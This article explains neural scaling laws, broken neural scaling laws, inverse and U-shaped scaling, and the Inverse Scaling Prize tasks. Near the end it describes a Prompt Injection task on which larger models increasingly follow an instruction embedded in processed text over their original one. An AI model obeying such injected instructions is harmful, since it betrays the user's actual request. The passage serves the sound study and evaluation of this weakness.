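# Broken Neural Scaling Laws, Inverse Scaling and Other Departures from Smooth Power Laws

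## What is a neural scaling law, and in what ways can it fail?

A neural network is a computer program with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values through repeated small corrections based on example data. Networks generally make fewer errors when they have more parameters or are trained with more data or computing power. A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a network's performance to one of these quantities. To save money, developers train a series of small networks, fit such a formula to the results, and extend the curve to estimate how well a much more expensive network would do. This extrapolation works only if the curve keeps its shape beyond the last measured point. It often does, but on some tasks the curve bends, reverses direction, or falls faster than the usual formula allows.

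### The power law and its exponent

The usual formula is a power law:

y = a + b·x^(−c)

Here y is the network's error and x is the quantity that grows, such as the number of training examples. The constants a, b and c come from the fit. The constant a is the floor, the error that remains however large x becomes. A model that predicts text must have a floor because the preceding words don't always determine the next one. The constant b sets the height of the curve above the floor, and the exponent c sets how fast error falls as x grows.

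Subtracting a from both sides and taking logarithms gives log(y − a) = log b − c·log x, which is a straight line with slope −c on a plot with two logarithmic axes. Every tenfold increase in x lowers the line by the same distance. If a researcher plots y itself, the line flattens as y nears the floor a, which is easy to mistake for a change in the law. A wrong estimate of a is harder to notice, because the fit can look straight over the measured range and diverge from the true values beyond it.

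In 1994, Corinna Cortes and colleagues became the first to model a multilayer network's test error as a power of the training set's size plus a constant, according to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022). Joel Hestness and colleagues showed in 2017 that this form holds over many orders of magnitude. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues brought scaling laws into the mainstream and extended the form to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training uses. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularized a version in 2022 that combines parameters and data in one formula. They used it to find that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, whereas Kaplan's group had held that parameters should grow much faster. The new result meant that many early language models had been trained on too little text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) report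 in *Small-Scale Experiments* that later researchers traced the disagreement to choices of method, such as which parameters to count, that matter most in small models.

Hoffmann's formula is L = a + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss (the error measure used in training), N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data and a is the floor that the loss approaches as N and D grow. Training compute C is roughly proportional to N times D, so with fixed compute, a larger model must be trained on less data. For a given C, the loss is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the loss above a then falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of C, and the exponent for compute is α/2, half the exponent for parameters or data.

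These exponents are small. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) cite an exponent of 0.095 for how a large language model's loss scales with training data. Since 10^(−0.095) is about 0.80, ten times the data still leaves 80% of the loss. Halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.095), or roughly 1,500 times the data. They also note that reducing an error rate from 3% to 2% might require ten times more data, compute or energy. If the floor is ignored, that implies 10^(−c) = 2/3, so the exponent is about 0.18. At the same exponent, going from 2% to 1% would require a further factor of about 50. The exponents they cite for machine translation are larger, between 0.35 and 0.48, at which ten times the data cuts the loss to between 45% and 33% of its former value.

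Small changes in the exponent therefore greatly change the resources needed. If the 0.095 in the language example doubled to 0.19, halving the loss would take about 38 times the data instead of 1,500. A forecaster who misses a change of slope can be wrong by a similar margin.

### Upstream loss and downstream performance

Upstream performance is performance on the training objective. For a language model, this is usually measured by cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In an example from Sorscher and colleagues, ten times as much data lowers a model's loss from about 3.4 to 2.8 nats. Perplexity therefore falls from about 30 to 16, as if the model had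 gone from guessing among 30 equally likely tokens to guessing among 16.

The power law works best for upstream loss, though Caballero and colleagues write that it holds "typically (but not always!)". Some apparent failures here come from careless experiments. Before training, a researcher must choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction. Lourie and colleagues fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each scale, no law was visible. Sixteen were still too few for a reliable fit, 64 gave a clear but imprecise law, and 256 gave an accurate one. Small models were more sensitive to these settings: 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, against 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning can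 therefore distort the small-model end of the curve, which is where the forecast starts.

Most people care less about a language model's loss than about how well it does tasks such as answering questions or writing programs, which is called downstream performance. Forecasters often predict it in two steps, first estimating the loss from scale and then the task score from the loss. There is good reason to hope this works, because models of different sizes that reach the same loss tend to score similarly on downstream tasks. But the relation between loss and task score need not be a simple curve, and the choice of score can change its shape completely.

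### When the metric makes the jump

Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Under an all-or-nothing metric, the model scores only if all ten are right, which happens with probability p^10. Suppose also that the error on each step follows a power law, starting at 0.5 and halving with every tenfold increase in scale. Over four such increases, success on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 6%, 26%, 52% and 73%. On a test of 200 questions, the smallest model would most likely score zero, and so would any smaller ones. A researcher who had only those models would see a flat line and no sign of the later improvement.

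Researchers call it emergence when models below a certain size perform near chance or show no trend, and larger ones suddenly do well. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the choice of metric can produce these jumps. On their account, the underlying ability improves smoothly, but a strict scoring rule hides the progress until models get nearly every step right, while a rule that gives partial credit shows gradual improvement.

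Someone who needs a working program has little use for one with nine correct steps out of ten, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters, and under that score the jump is real. The choice of metric also probably doesn't explain every jump.

In their meta-analysis *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) accept that a different metric sometimes removes the jump, but they point to work by Rosie Zhao and colleagues in which some breakthroughs remain "stubbornly emergent".

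The two sides are partly answering different questions. Partial credit helps a forecaster, who can measure p in small models, extrapolate it and raise the result to the tenth power, while the user's objection is about what the finished model is good for. The forecaster's method is also fragile. It requires knowing how many steps a task has and whether they fail independently, and it magnifies small errors, so a p of 0.97 instead of 0.99 lowers the final score from 0.90 to 0.74. This mechanism also cannot explain why larger models do worse on some tasks, because p^10 rises whenever p does.

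### The shapes a curve can take

In the mildest departure from a power law, error plotted on logarithmic axes falls along a shallow straight line, then passes through a short curved region, called a break, into a steeper line. Caballero and colleagues designed their broken neural scaling law to join such segments smoothly. A forecaster who has data only from before the break will overestimate later error, or underestimate it if the steeper segment comes first.

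In inverse scaling, performance gets worse as models grow. For example, accuracy might fall from 60% to 50% to 40% over two tenfold increases in size. A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected tasks of this kind. If a still larger model then reaches 70%, the curve is U-shaped. Inverted-U scaling is the opposite, with accuracy rising from 40% to 65% and then falling to 45%. No plain power law can fit either shape, because its slope, −bc·x^(−c−1), never changes sign. The early part of the curve also shows no sign of the reversal, since the left half of a U looks like lasting inverse scaling and the left half of an inverted U looks like steady improvement.

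In the last departure, which is desirable, error falls faster than under any power law. Each halving of the error multiplies the required data by a constant factor under a power law with no floor, but only adds a constant number of examples under an exponential law. On logarithmic axes, the exponential curve therefore gets steeper as data grows. Sorscher and colleagues sought this kind of improvement through data pruning, which means discarding part of a training set before training.

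### How common the departures are

On downstream tasks, irregular curves may well be the norm. Lourie and colleagues went back to 46 tasks on which Samir Gadre and colleagues had tested language models in 2024, and sorted them by the shape of the relation between pretraining loss and task score. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, showed smooth, predictable improvement, meaning a close fit to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The other 28 fell into five groups:

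- inverse, where scores fell as the loss improved;
- nonmonotonic, where they changed direction;
- noisy, where they improved too erratically for a good fit;
- trendless;
- breakthrough, where they followed an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning.

The 61% measures how often a simple forecast is unsafe, not the share of tasks on which scale does not help, since models do improve on the noisy and breakthrough tasks. The figure also comes from a single suite of tests, although the suite includes well-known ones.

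The same task can also change category from one study to another, which is more troubling. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of Ian Magnusson and colleagues on ten tasks that both groups had used. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, gave a nonmonotonic curve in Gadre's data and a clean scaling law in Magnusson's. The two setups differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in Magnusson's data because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. The testing software had contained wrong answer labels for another task, SIQA, so the researchers left it out of their analysis.

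The text used to measure the loss also matters. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one collection of web text appeared to improve sooner than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but later when they measured it on computer code. A downstream scaling law is therefore specific to the combination of training data, data used to measure loss, and test, and a forecaster has to check it again when any of these changes. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and say that better techniques may make such laws more reliable.

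### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

The gap between upstream and downstream performance became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity serve as a common measure for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards. These standards would include limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI behavior well enough. Jared Kaplan, known for the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agreed that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training, but objected that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

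*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan's reply that illustrate the objection. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost identical losses of 0.902 to 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss alone could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

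It is harder to say how much progress such a limit would miss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. The 95% confidence interval for that share is 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a cap on perplexity pushed developers to put all their effort into the later stages.

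## Can one formula describe and predict scaling curves that bend?

In 2023, Caballero and colleagues presented the broken neural scaling law (BNSL) at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They wanted a single formula that would cover straight, bent and reversing curves, and they borrowed its form from astrophysics, where researchers commonly use smoothly broken power laws to describe data. Danny Hernandez and colleagues had written down an equivalent of the one-break case in 2021, but only in passing, and they did not fit it to data.

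### How the formula works

The formula is:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · Π (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

The symbols y, x, a and b mean the same as in an ordinary power law, and Π stands for a product with one bracketed factor for each of the n breaks. The other constants describe the curve's shape:

- c₀ is the exponent of the first segment.
- dᵢ is the value of x at which break i occurs.
- cᵢ is the change in the exponent at break i. A positive value makes error fall faster, and a negative one makes it fall more slowly or rise.
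- fᵢ sets the width of break i. Small values give a sharp corner and large values a gradual bend.

With no breaks, the formula has no product term and is an ordinary power law. Far below a break, (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ) is close to zero, so that break's factor is close to 1 and has almost no effect. Far above the break, the 1 inside the bracket is negligible. The fᵢ terms in the exponents then cancel, and the factor becomes approximately (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), which adds cᵢ to the decay exponent.

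Suppose that a = 0, b = 1 and c₀ = 0.1, and that there is one break with c₁ = 0.4, d₁ = 10^6 and f₁ = 0.1. At x = 10^4, the break's factor is practically 1 and the error is 10^(−0.4), or 0.398. At x = 10^8, the first part of the formula gives 10^(−0.8), or 0.158. In the break's factor, x/d₁ is 100, its tenth power is 10^20, and (1 + 10^20)^(−0.04) is also about 0.158, so the error is about 0.025. A forecaster who extended the first segment would have predicted 0.158, more than six times the actual error.

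### Curves that change direction

Two breaks are enough to make error stay flat, rise and then fall. With b = 0.4 and c₀ = 0, the curve starts flat at 0.40. Suppose the first break, at 10^4, has c₁ = −0.1 and the second, at 10^6, has c₂ = 0.4. If both are as sharp as in the last example, error climbs to about 0.62 at 10^6 and drops to 0.16 at 10^8.

Real networks show a similar pattern, known as double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as scale grows. The peak tends to lie near the size at which a network can only just fit all its training examples. Caballero and colleagues fitted BNSL to double descent curves that Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues had measured in translation models. They needed two breaks to fit the curve for model width, and the formula then accurately predicted the performance of larger models they had left out of the fit.

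None of the four earlier formulas they compared can fit a curve that both rises and falls. Three of them, a plain power law, a power law with a floor, and a version with an extra shift constant, move in only one direction. The fourth, which Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed in 2022, includes the error of random guessing as well as the floor. It gives scale as a function of error, so each error level can belong to only one scale, but a curve that rises and falls passes through some error levels more than once.

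The three simpler formulas also cannot produce an inflection point, where a curve's curvature changes sign, because their second derivatives never change sign. On linear axes, a falling power law is steepest at the start and flattens from then on. Progress on some tasks instead starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, which requires an inflection point. Alabdulmohsin's formula and BNSL can both produce one.

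### The extrapolation tests

Caballero and colleagues tested the formulas on a public benchmark that Alabdulmohsin's group had assembled. They fitted each formula to results from the smaller training sets and scored its predictions for the larger ones by root mean squared log error. To compute this, they took the logarithm of predicted error over actual error at each held-out point, squared it, averaged the squares and took the square root. A score of 0.04 means a typical miss of about 4%.

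BNSL extrapolated best on 50 of the 72 vision tasks (69.44%), and Alabdulmohsin's formula was second at 13.89%. On the 20 language tasks, BNSL was best on 75%, and no other formula was best on more than 10%.

However, a count of wins does not show how large they were. For one language model with about a billion parameters, BNSL scored 0.0010 and the power law with a floor scored 0.0017, a difference few forecasters would notice. BNSL also lost badly in some cases. On one version of Caltech101, an object recognition test, it scored 0.193 against 0.083 for a plain power law.

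The formula also extrapolated well outside the benchmark, for example on image generators, game-playing agents and the pruned datasets of Sorscher and colleagues. One of these extrapolations reached scales more than 100,000 times larger than any in the fit. But most of the published plots cover the area around a single break that is already visible in the fitted points. They show that BNSL can continue a curve after a known break, which is easier than predicting a new one.

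### Why a sharp break comes without warning

Caballero and colleagues looked for the limits of their method on a small task, four-digit addition. They trained a one-block transformer on between 144 and 1,008 examples, averaging more than 1,000 training runs at each size to reduce noise. Error falls slowly until a break at around 415 examples, then steeply. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only if the fit included some runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the number at the break.

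To test whether the remaining noise was the cause, "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" repeated the exercise on a noiseless simulation of the fitted curve, which is what infinitely many training runs would give. The fit still needed points from training sets of at least 415 examples, almost at the break.

In the worked example, the break is sharp (f₁ = 0.1), and error at half the break's position is only 0.004% below the first segment, which no realistic experiment would detect. With a more gradual break (f₁ = 1), it would be 15% below. A gradual break therefore affects the data long before x reaches d₁, and a forecaster with enough training runs could in principle estimate where it lies. For a sharp break well beyond the data, "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" states that no method of extrapolating past it currently exists.

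A sharp break that has already occurred causes a different problem, because points from before it are often little help in predicting the segment that follows. "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" therefore sometimes leaves them out of the fit. But in some of the paper's examples, only one fitted point lay beyond the last break, and one point cannot determine a slope, so the fit also had to rely on earlier points.

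### Is the formula too flexible?

A BNSL with n breaks has 3 + 3n constants, so a curve with one break has six and a curve with two has nine. That is a lot to fit for large language models, because each data point requires an expensive training run. The published results for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cover eight sizes. Caballero and colleagues fitted curves to the seven smallest and predicted the largest, so a one-break curve had only one more data point than constants. They present tasks on which this worked, but acknowledge that on many others the results vary so much between training runs that a forecaster would need considerably more than seven sizes. Because the GPT-3 successes are selected examples, they are weak evidence of how often the method would work on a new task.

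"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" fits the formula by searching a grid of possible constants, then refining the best candidate by least squares on the logarithms of the errors. To choose n, the number of breaks, the paper suggests setting aside the largest few of the points available for fitting, trying different values of n on the rest, and keeping the one that best predicts the points set aside. A forecaster can decide how many early points to crop in the same way.

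The most basic objection to BNSL is that it can fit any smooth curve if given enough segments, so a close fit to a finished curve is no evidence for the formula. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* acknowledges this and judges the formula by how well it predicts results at larger scales that were not used in the fit.

Accuracy on held-out points is a good answer to the worry about the number of constants, at least where data are plentiful, because a curve fitted to noise would usually miss those points. It answers the worries about cropping and the choice of n only if the forecaster makes both choices without looking at the held-out points. The suggested procedure meets that condition, but the paper calls it "one way" of choosing and does not say that every reported result followed it. The authors think it fairly likely that some variant of a smoothly broken power law is the "true" form for many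 or all neural networks, but another flexible formula might forecast equally well, so held-out accuracy cannot settle whether BNSL is the underlying law.

A curve can also bend without any breaks. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict what a robot's cameras will show after an action, and describes their error as L = A·C^(α − γ·ln C) + E, where C is training compute and E is the floor. On logarithmic axes, with E subtracted, this is a parabola, so the slope changes steadily with scale. The formula has four constants instead of the six in a one-break BNSL, and it predicted the quality of models well beyond the scale of the fit. For a curve that bends gently, BNSL's extra constants may not help much.

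### A test by another group

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) made an independent comparison in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. Their own method, NSL-PFN, is a transformer trained on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves. Some of these fall smoothly, some have one to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again. Given the first points of a real curve, the network outputs a probability distribution for the later ones, which shows how uncertain the prediction is. BNSL, as fitted in its original paper, gives only a single curve.

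The table shows the average log error of four methods, where lower is better. The researchers took 192 curves from ColPret, a large collection of language model training results.

| Method | Vision | Language | ColPret | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.114 |
| Alabdulmohsin's formula | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| BNSL | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
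| NSL-PFN | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.034 |

BNSL roughly halves the error of the older formulas on double descent, where its flexibility is necessary. It barely beats Alabdulmohsin's formula on the vision curves, and it did worst of the five formulas compared on ColPret, behind even the plain power law.

The vision result is odd because BNSL had won clearly on these same 72 curves. This is partly because a method can win often and still have a few large misses, but the two papers' fits also differ. On the ImageNet tasks, which test the recognition of everyday objects and animals, BNSL's scores average about 0.006 in Caballero and colleagues' paper and 0.012 in Lee and colleagues'. On ten tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of language tests, the averages are 0.007 and 0.016. The two papers agree almost exactly on the scores for Alabdulmohsin's formula. BNSL's accuracy thus seems to depend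 heavily on how a researcher fits it, which is a practical weakness even if the original scores are right.

BNSL also has trouble when the data stop while error is rising. It predicts that error will keep rising forever, whereas in double descent it eventually falls. NSL-PFN predicts the later fall because the artificial curves it was trained on always contain one. It has no better way than BNSL to predict a break while error is still falling, and when it was given only the first descent of one double descent curve, it missed the rise that followed. Lee and colleagues regard such cases as inherently too hard, and they trained the network to assume that a falling curve will continue its current trend.

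Their experiments support the idea of breaks. Adding breaks to the artificial curves cut the network's error from 0.038 to 0.032 on vision and from 0.032 to 0.027 on ColPret. Adding rises as well greatly improved the predictions for double descent but made the language predictions slightly worse.

### Doing without a formula

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a network called NeuNeu on real results instead of artificial curves. The data came from 144 training runs of language models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. NeuNeu takes a new model's task scores from the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve, an S-shaped formula that converts average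 loss into accuracy.

BNSL was one of the baselines, and it too was used to convert loss to accuracy. Of ten well-known tests and groups of tests, it beat the logistic curve on four and lost to it on six. It had the lowest error of any method on BoolQ, which had seemed to show no trend in Magnusson's data. On model families that were not used in the fit, both formulas had errors about four times as large as on families that were.

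This comparison is limited evidence against BNSL because it doesn't test the formula's original use, which is to extend a single curve from its own earlier points. Hu and colleagues gave both formulas the advantage of the true future loss, but they fitted one fixed curve per task and did not adjust it to the new run's early scores, which NeuNeu received. They found that about 90% of the improvement over the logistic curve came from using a neural predictor with the observed scores, and only 10% from the token probabilities. The experiment mainly shows that the relation between loss and accuracy does not carry over well from one family of models to another.

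NeuNeu is also useful for choosing between training runs. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish better 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curve. But the researchers have so far tested it only on classification tasks, and its 19.5 million parameters are much harder to interpret than a formula's few constants.

### Several quantities at once

BNSL describes how performance changes as one quantity grows, but developers usually change several together. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to any number of inputs, such as parameters, data, training steps and learning rate. With two inputs, the straight segments become flat planes on logarithmic axes, and a break becomes a line where two planes meet, so the position of a break in one input can depend on the value of the other. Further terms describe overfitting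 (learning peculiarities of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones) and the harm from badly chosen settings.

The unified law extrapolated best on 14 of 23 vision tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Most of the formulas it was compared with were simplified versions of it. The two established formulas in the comparison, Hoffmann's and a variant for repeated training data, were not the best on any task. On ImageNet, with data, steps and parameters all varying, the unified law's log error was 0.017, compared with 0.254 for the repeated-data formula.

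The simplified versions matter for the objection about flexibility. Caballero and colleagues prove that, with enough breaks, the simplest version can approximate any continuous positive function over a bounded range, because on logarithmic axes it has the form of a small neural network. The full law is no more expressive, so if it forecasts better, the reason must be its built-in restrictions. One restriction concerns reversals. Caballero and colleagues found that these always seem to follow the sum of two power laws, one falling and one rising. In such a sum, the change of slope determines how sharp the turn is, so BNSL's separate constant for sharpness is unnecessary.

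The unified law accurately extrapolated the training curve for sparse parity, a puzzle in which a network must discover which 4 of 40 input bits determine the answer. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. However, a noiseless simulation again showed that the law extrapolates accurately only if the fitted points come sufficiently close to every break.

### What might cause a break

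Knowing what causes a break might help predict it when the early part of the curve does not reveal it. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) propose a cause for one kind of break, which they call loss deceleration, where a language model's loss falls quickly early in training and then abruptly starts to fall more slowly. They fitted a one-break BNSL to the loss curves of models with 14 million to 7 billion parameters, with training steps as x.

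The break came after 3,700 to 6,000 steps in every model, but larger models generally reached a lower loss before it and improved faster afterwards. The 14-million-parameter model slowed down at a loss of 4.05, and its exponent from then on was 0.013, so ten times as many steps would cut the loss by only 3%. The 7-billion-parameter model slowed down at a loss of 2.64, and its exponent was then 0.053, which would give a cut of about 11%.

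The researchers attribute the slowdown to zero-sum learning, in which a correction that helps the model predict some tokens makes it worse at others. To measure this, they compared the net change in loss with the sum of the individual changes, ignoring their signs. During deceleration, the share that cancels out rose from about 50% to 95%, which reduced progress tenfold. Smaller individual changes reduced it by only a further factor of 1.5.

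Mircea and colleagues trace the cancellation between tokens to their gradients, the directions in which each token would push the model's parameters. These gradients increasingly oppose one another, but it is less clear why they start to do so at a particular step. The break also occurs within a single training run, so it does not explain why a task might suddenly become easier for larger models. But it appears at a similar point in models of very different sizes, so a developer who has seen it in small models can expect it in a large one before training starts.

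## Why do larger language models do worse on some tasks, and does the decline last?

A broken neural scaling law can fit a U-shaped curve, but it doesn't explain why accuracy falls. One likely reason is that models are trained to predict text, and on some tasks the most likely continuation is not the correct answer, so a better predictor may do worse. The Inverse Scaling Prize, launched in 2022, was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse.

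### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest and its results. Each entry contained at least 300 test questions and plots of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on them. The organizers then ran the questions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, whose training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 operations. The Anthropic and DeepMind models were private, so entrants could not select questions based on those models' errors.

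Crowd workers also answered at least 50 questions from each winning task, and they agreed with the entrants' answers at least 98% of the time. Without this check, an entrant could easily fake inverse scaling by swapping the labels in a true-or-false quiz. Better models would then give more correct answers and receive lower scores.

The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. The organizers awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000, but no second prize ($20,000) or grand prize ($100,000) because no task met the criteria for either. Many entries showed a clear decline but lacked enough evidence that it would matter in the real world. Because the winning tasks were selected for showing inverse scaling, they are evidence that it exists but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

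### Four proposed causes

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by the probable cause of the decline. One cause they name is a strong prior, meaning that what the model learned in training outweighs the instruction in the prompt. In Memo Trap, for example, the model is asked to give a famous phrase an unusual ending, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". A model that has memorized the phrase more firmly is more likely to choose "fonder". In most model series, accuracy on Memo Trap fell steadily with scale. Training models to follow instructions does not reliably prevent the decline. On a related task, which asks for an exact copy of a sentence that contains a mistake, the decline was steeper in two series that had received such training.

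Another proposed cause is unwanted imitation, in which models reproduce errors common in human writing. The example is the Modus Tollens task, named after a rule of logic that people often misapply: if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false. One question states that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that John has no dog, then asks whether it follows that he has no pet, which it does. Most smaller models scored near 100% on the task and most larger ones near 0%. But the correct answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes", so a model that always says "Yes" gets a perfect score without using any logic. The drop may therefore reflect a change in which word the models favor, so it is weak evidence that they learned a human fallacy.

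A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the intended one but leads to wrong answers on it. In NeQA, a program adds the word "not" to multiple-choice questions. One question asks which of two options a beagle is *not* a type of. Small models guess, while larger ones recognize that a beagle is a dog but miss the negation and choose "dog". In many model series, accuracy dropped below chance beyond roughly 10^22 operations.

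The last cause is a misleading pattern in the prompt's worked examples. Hindsight Neglect gives the model ten examples that ask whether a bet was a good decision. In all ten, the good bets win and the bad ones lose. In the final question, David wins a bet that gave him a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. The bet was still a bad one, with an expected loss of $46.70, but a model that follows the pattern will answer that it was good. Here too, accuracy started near chance and fell below it at around 10^22 operations.

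These causes are hypotheses that the organizers inferred from the content of the tasks and the shape of the curves, without isolating them by experiment. They also tested whether more worked examples would help, using up to 72 per prompt. The examples improved the trend on most tasks, including Modus Tollens, but made every tested model worse on Sig Figs, which asks models to round numbers to a given number of significant figures.

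### What happened in a larger model

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Tay and Le (2022) ran the eleven tasks on PaLM, a series of Google models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. By the paper's latest count, scaling became U-shaped on six tasks and stayed inverse on four, while performance on the remaining task improved throughout. The table gives PaLM's accuracy, in percent, on six of the eleven tasks. Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, and Repetitive Algebra surrounds an easy equation with others that mostly have the same answer.

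| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46 | 21 | 45 | 88 |
| Sig Figs | 41 | 38 | 35 | 74 |
| Modus Tollens | 100 | 0 | 13 | 51 |
| NeQA | 43 | 46 | 29 | 40 |
| Redefine | 71 | 69 | 62 | 52 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 8 | 24 | 44 | 90 |

Sources disagree on how many tasks count as U-shaped. Another version of the paper counts ten, while McKenzie and colleagues cite seven, apparently from a third version. They also object that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of the seven (NeQA, Memo Trap and the sentence-copying task). The reported scores differ too. In the version that counts ten, the largest PaLM scores 57.8% on Memo Trap, slightly above the smallest at 55.9%, whereas McKenzie and colleagues describe the series as ending below chance.

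The disagreement matters less for Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs, where the recovery is large. On NeQA, accuracy recovers but still ends below the 50% expected from random guessing. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a U-shaped curve does not mean a task is solved. Because there are only four model sizes, the upturn on some tasks depends on the result from a single model.

The prompt can affect accuracy as much as model size does. Adding a single worked example turned many of the declines into U-shaped curves, but the models don't always improve when a decline disappears. On Redefine Math, an early version of Redefine, accuracy without an example fell from 82% in the smallest PaLM to 48% in the largest. With one example and a new answer format, the decline disappeared because the small models got worse. The four sizes, from smallest to largest, then scored 45%, 51%, 52% and 45%.

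Step-by-step reasoning, in which the examples show intermediate steps and the model writes out its own, helped much more. It raised the largest PaLM model's score to 94% on Redefine Math, and the three larger models scored 49%, 68% and 85% on NeQA. Wei and colleagues tried this method on only four tasks, and it required handwritten reasoning examples. But none of the four tasks showed inverse scaling when the models reasoned step by step, so the original declines depended on the prompt as well as the model and were not a fixed limit on what the model could do.

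### How a distractor could produce a U

Wei and colleagues suggest that the U comes from distractor tasks. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models do the true one. Suppose that on a two-choice test a model guesses on a share n of the questions, does the distractor task on a share d and does the true task on a share t. It gets half of the first group right, none of the second and all of the third, so its accuracy is n/2 + t. With invented shares, this gives:

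| Model | Neither (n) | Distractor (d) | True (t) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Large | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The medium model is more capable than the small one but scores half as much. Because the three shares add up to 1, accuracy also equals 1/2 + (t − d)/2. A model therefore scores below chance exactly when it does the distractor task more often than the true one (d > t), and its accuracy recovers once t grows faster than d.

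Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation and call it speculative. They note that measuring the distractor task on its own would be an imperfect test, because the two tasks may interact. The explanation fits NeQA and Hindsight Neglect, where small models start near chance, but it fits less well where they start far above chance. The smallest PaLM scored 97% on an early version of the sentence-copying task, so it was not guessing. Perhaps it copied the words in the prompt, as the task requires, and larger models became less likely to do so as they learned to predict correct sentences.

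### Declines that come later or return

Performance can also improve with scale before it gets worse. Prompt Injection, another winning task, tests whether a model keeps to its original instruction when the text it is processing contains a new one. Performance improved up to about 10^21 operations and then got worse in every series, so the series that included small enough models showed an inverted U. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small models could not yet do the basic task, and that larger ones became good enough at following instructions to follow the wrong one. PaLM's loss rose from 0.14 for the smallest model to a peak of 1.16, then partly recovered to 0.38 for the largest. Because the task is scored by loss instead of accuracy, growing confidence in a wrong answer also counts as a decline.

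OpenAI supplied GPT-4 results for five tasks after the contest. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra and did well on a task about choosing useful new information. It scored below chance on Memo Trap, and below every GPT-3 model. Its results on the fifth task were mixed. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, and GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3 in more than scale, so its scores do not strictly extend the GPT-3 curves. They show, however, that the same model can do well on some tasks where performance had declined with scale and poorly on others.

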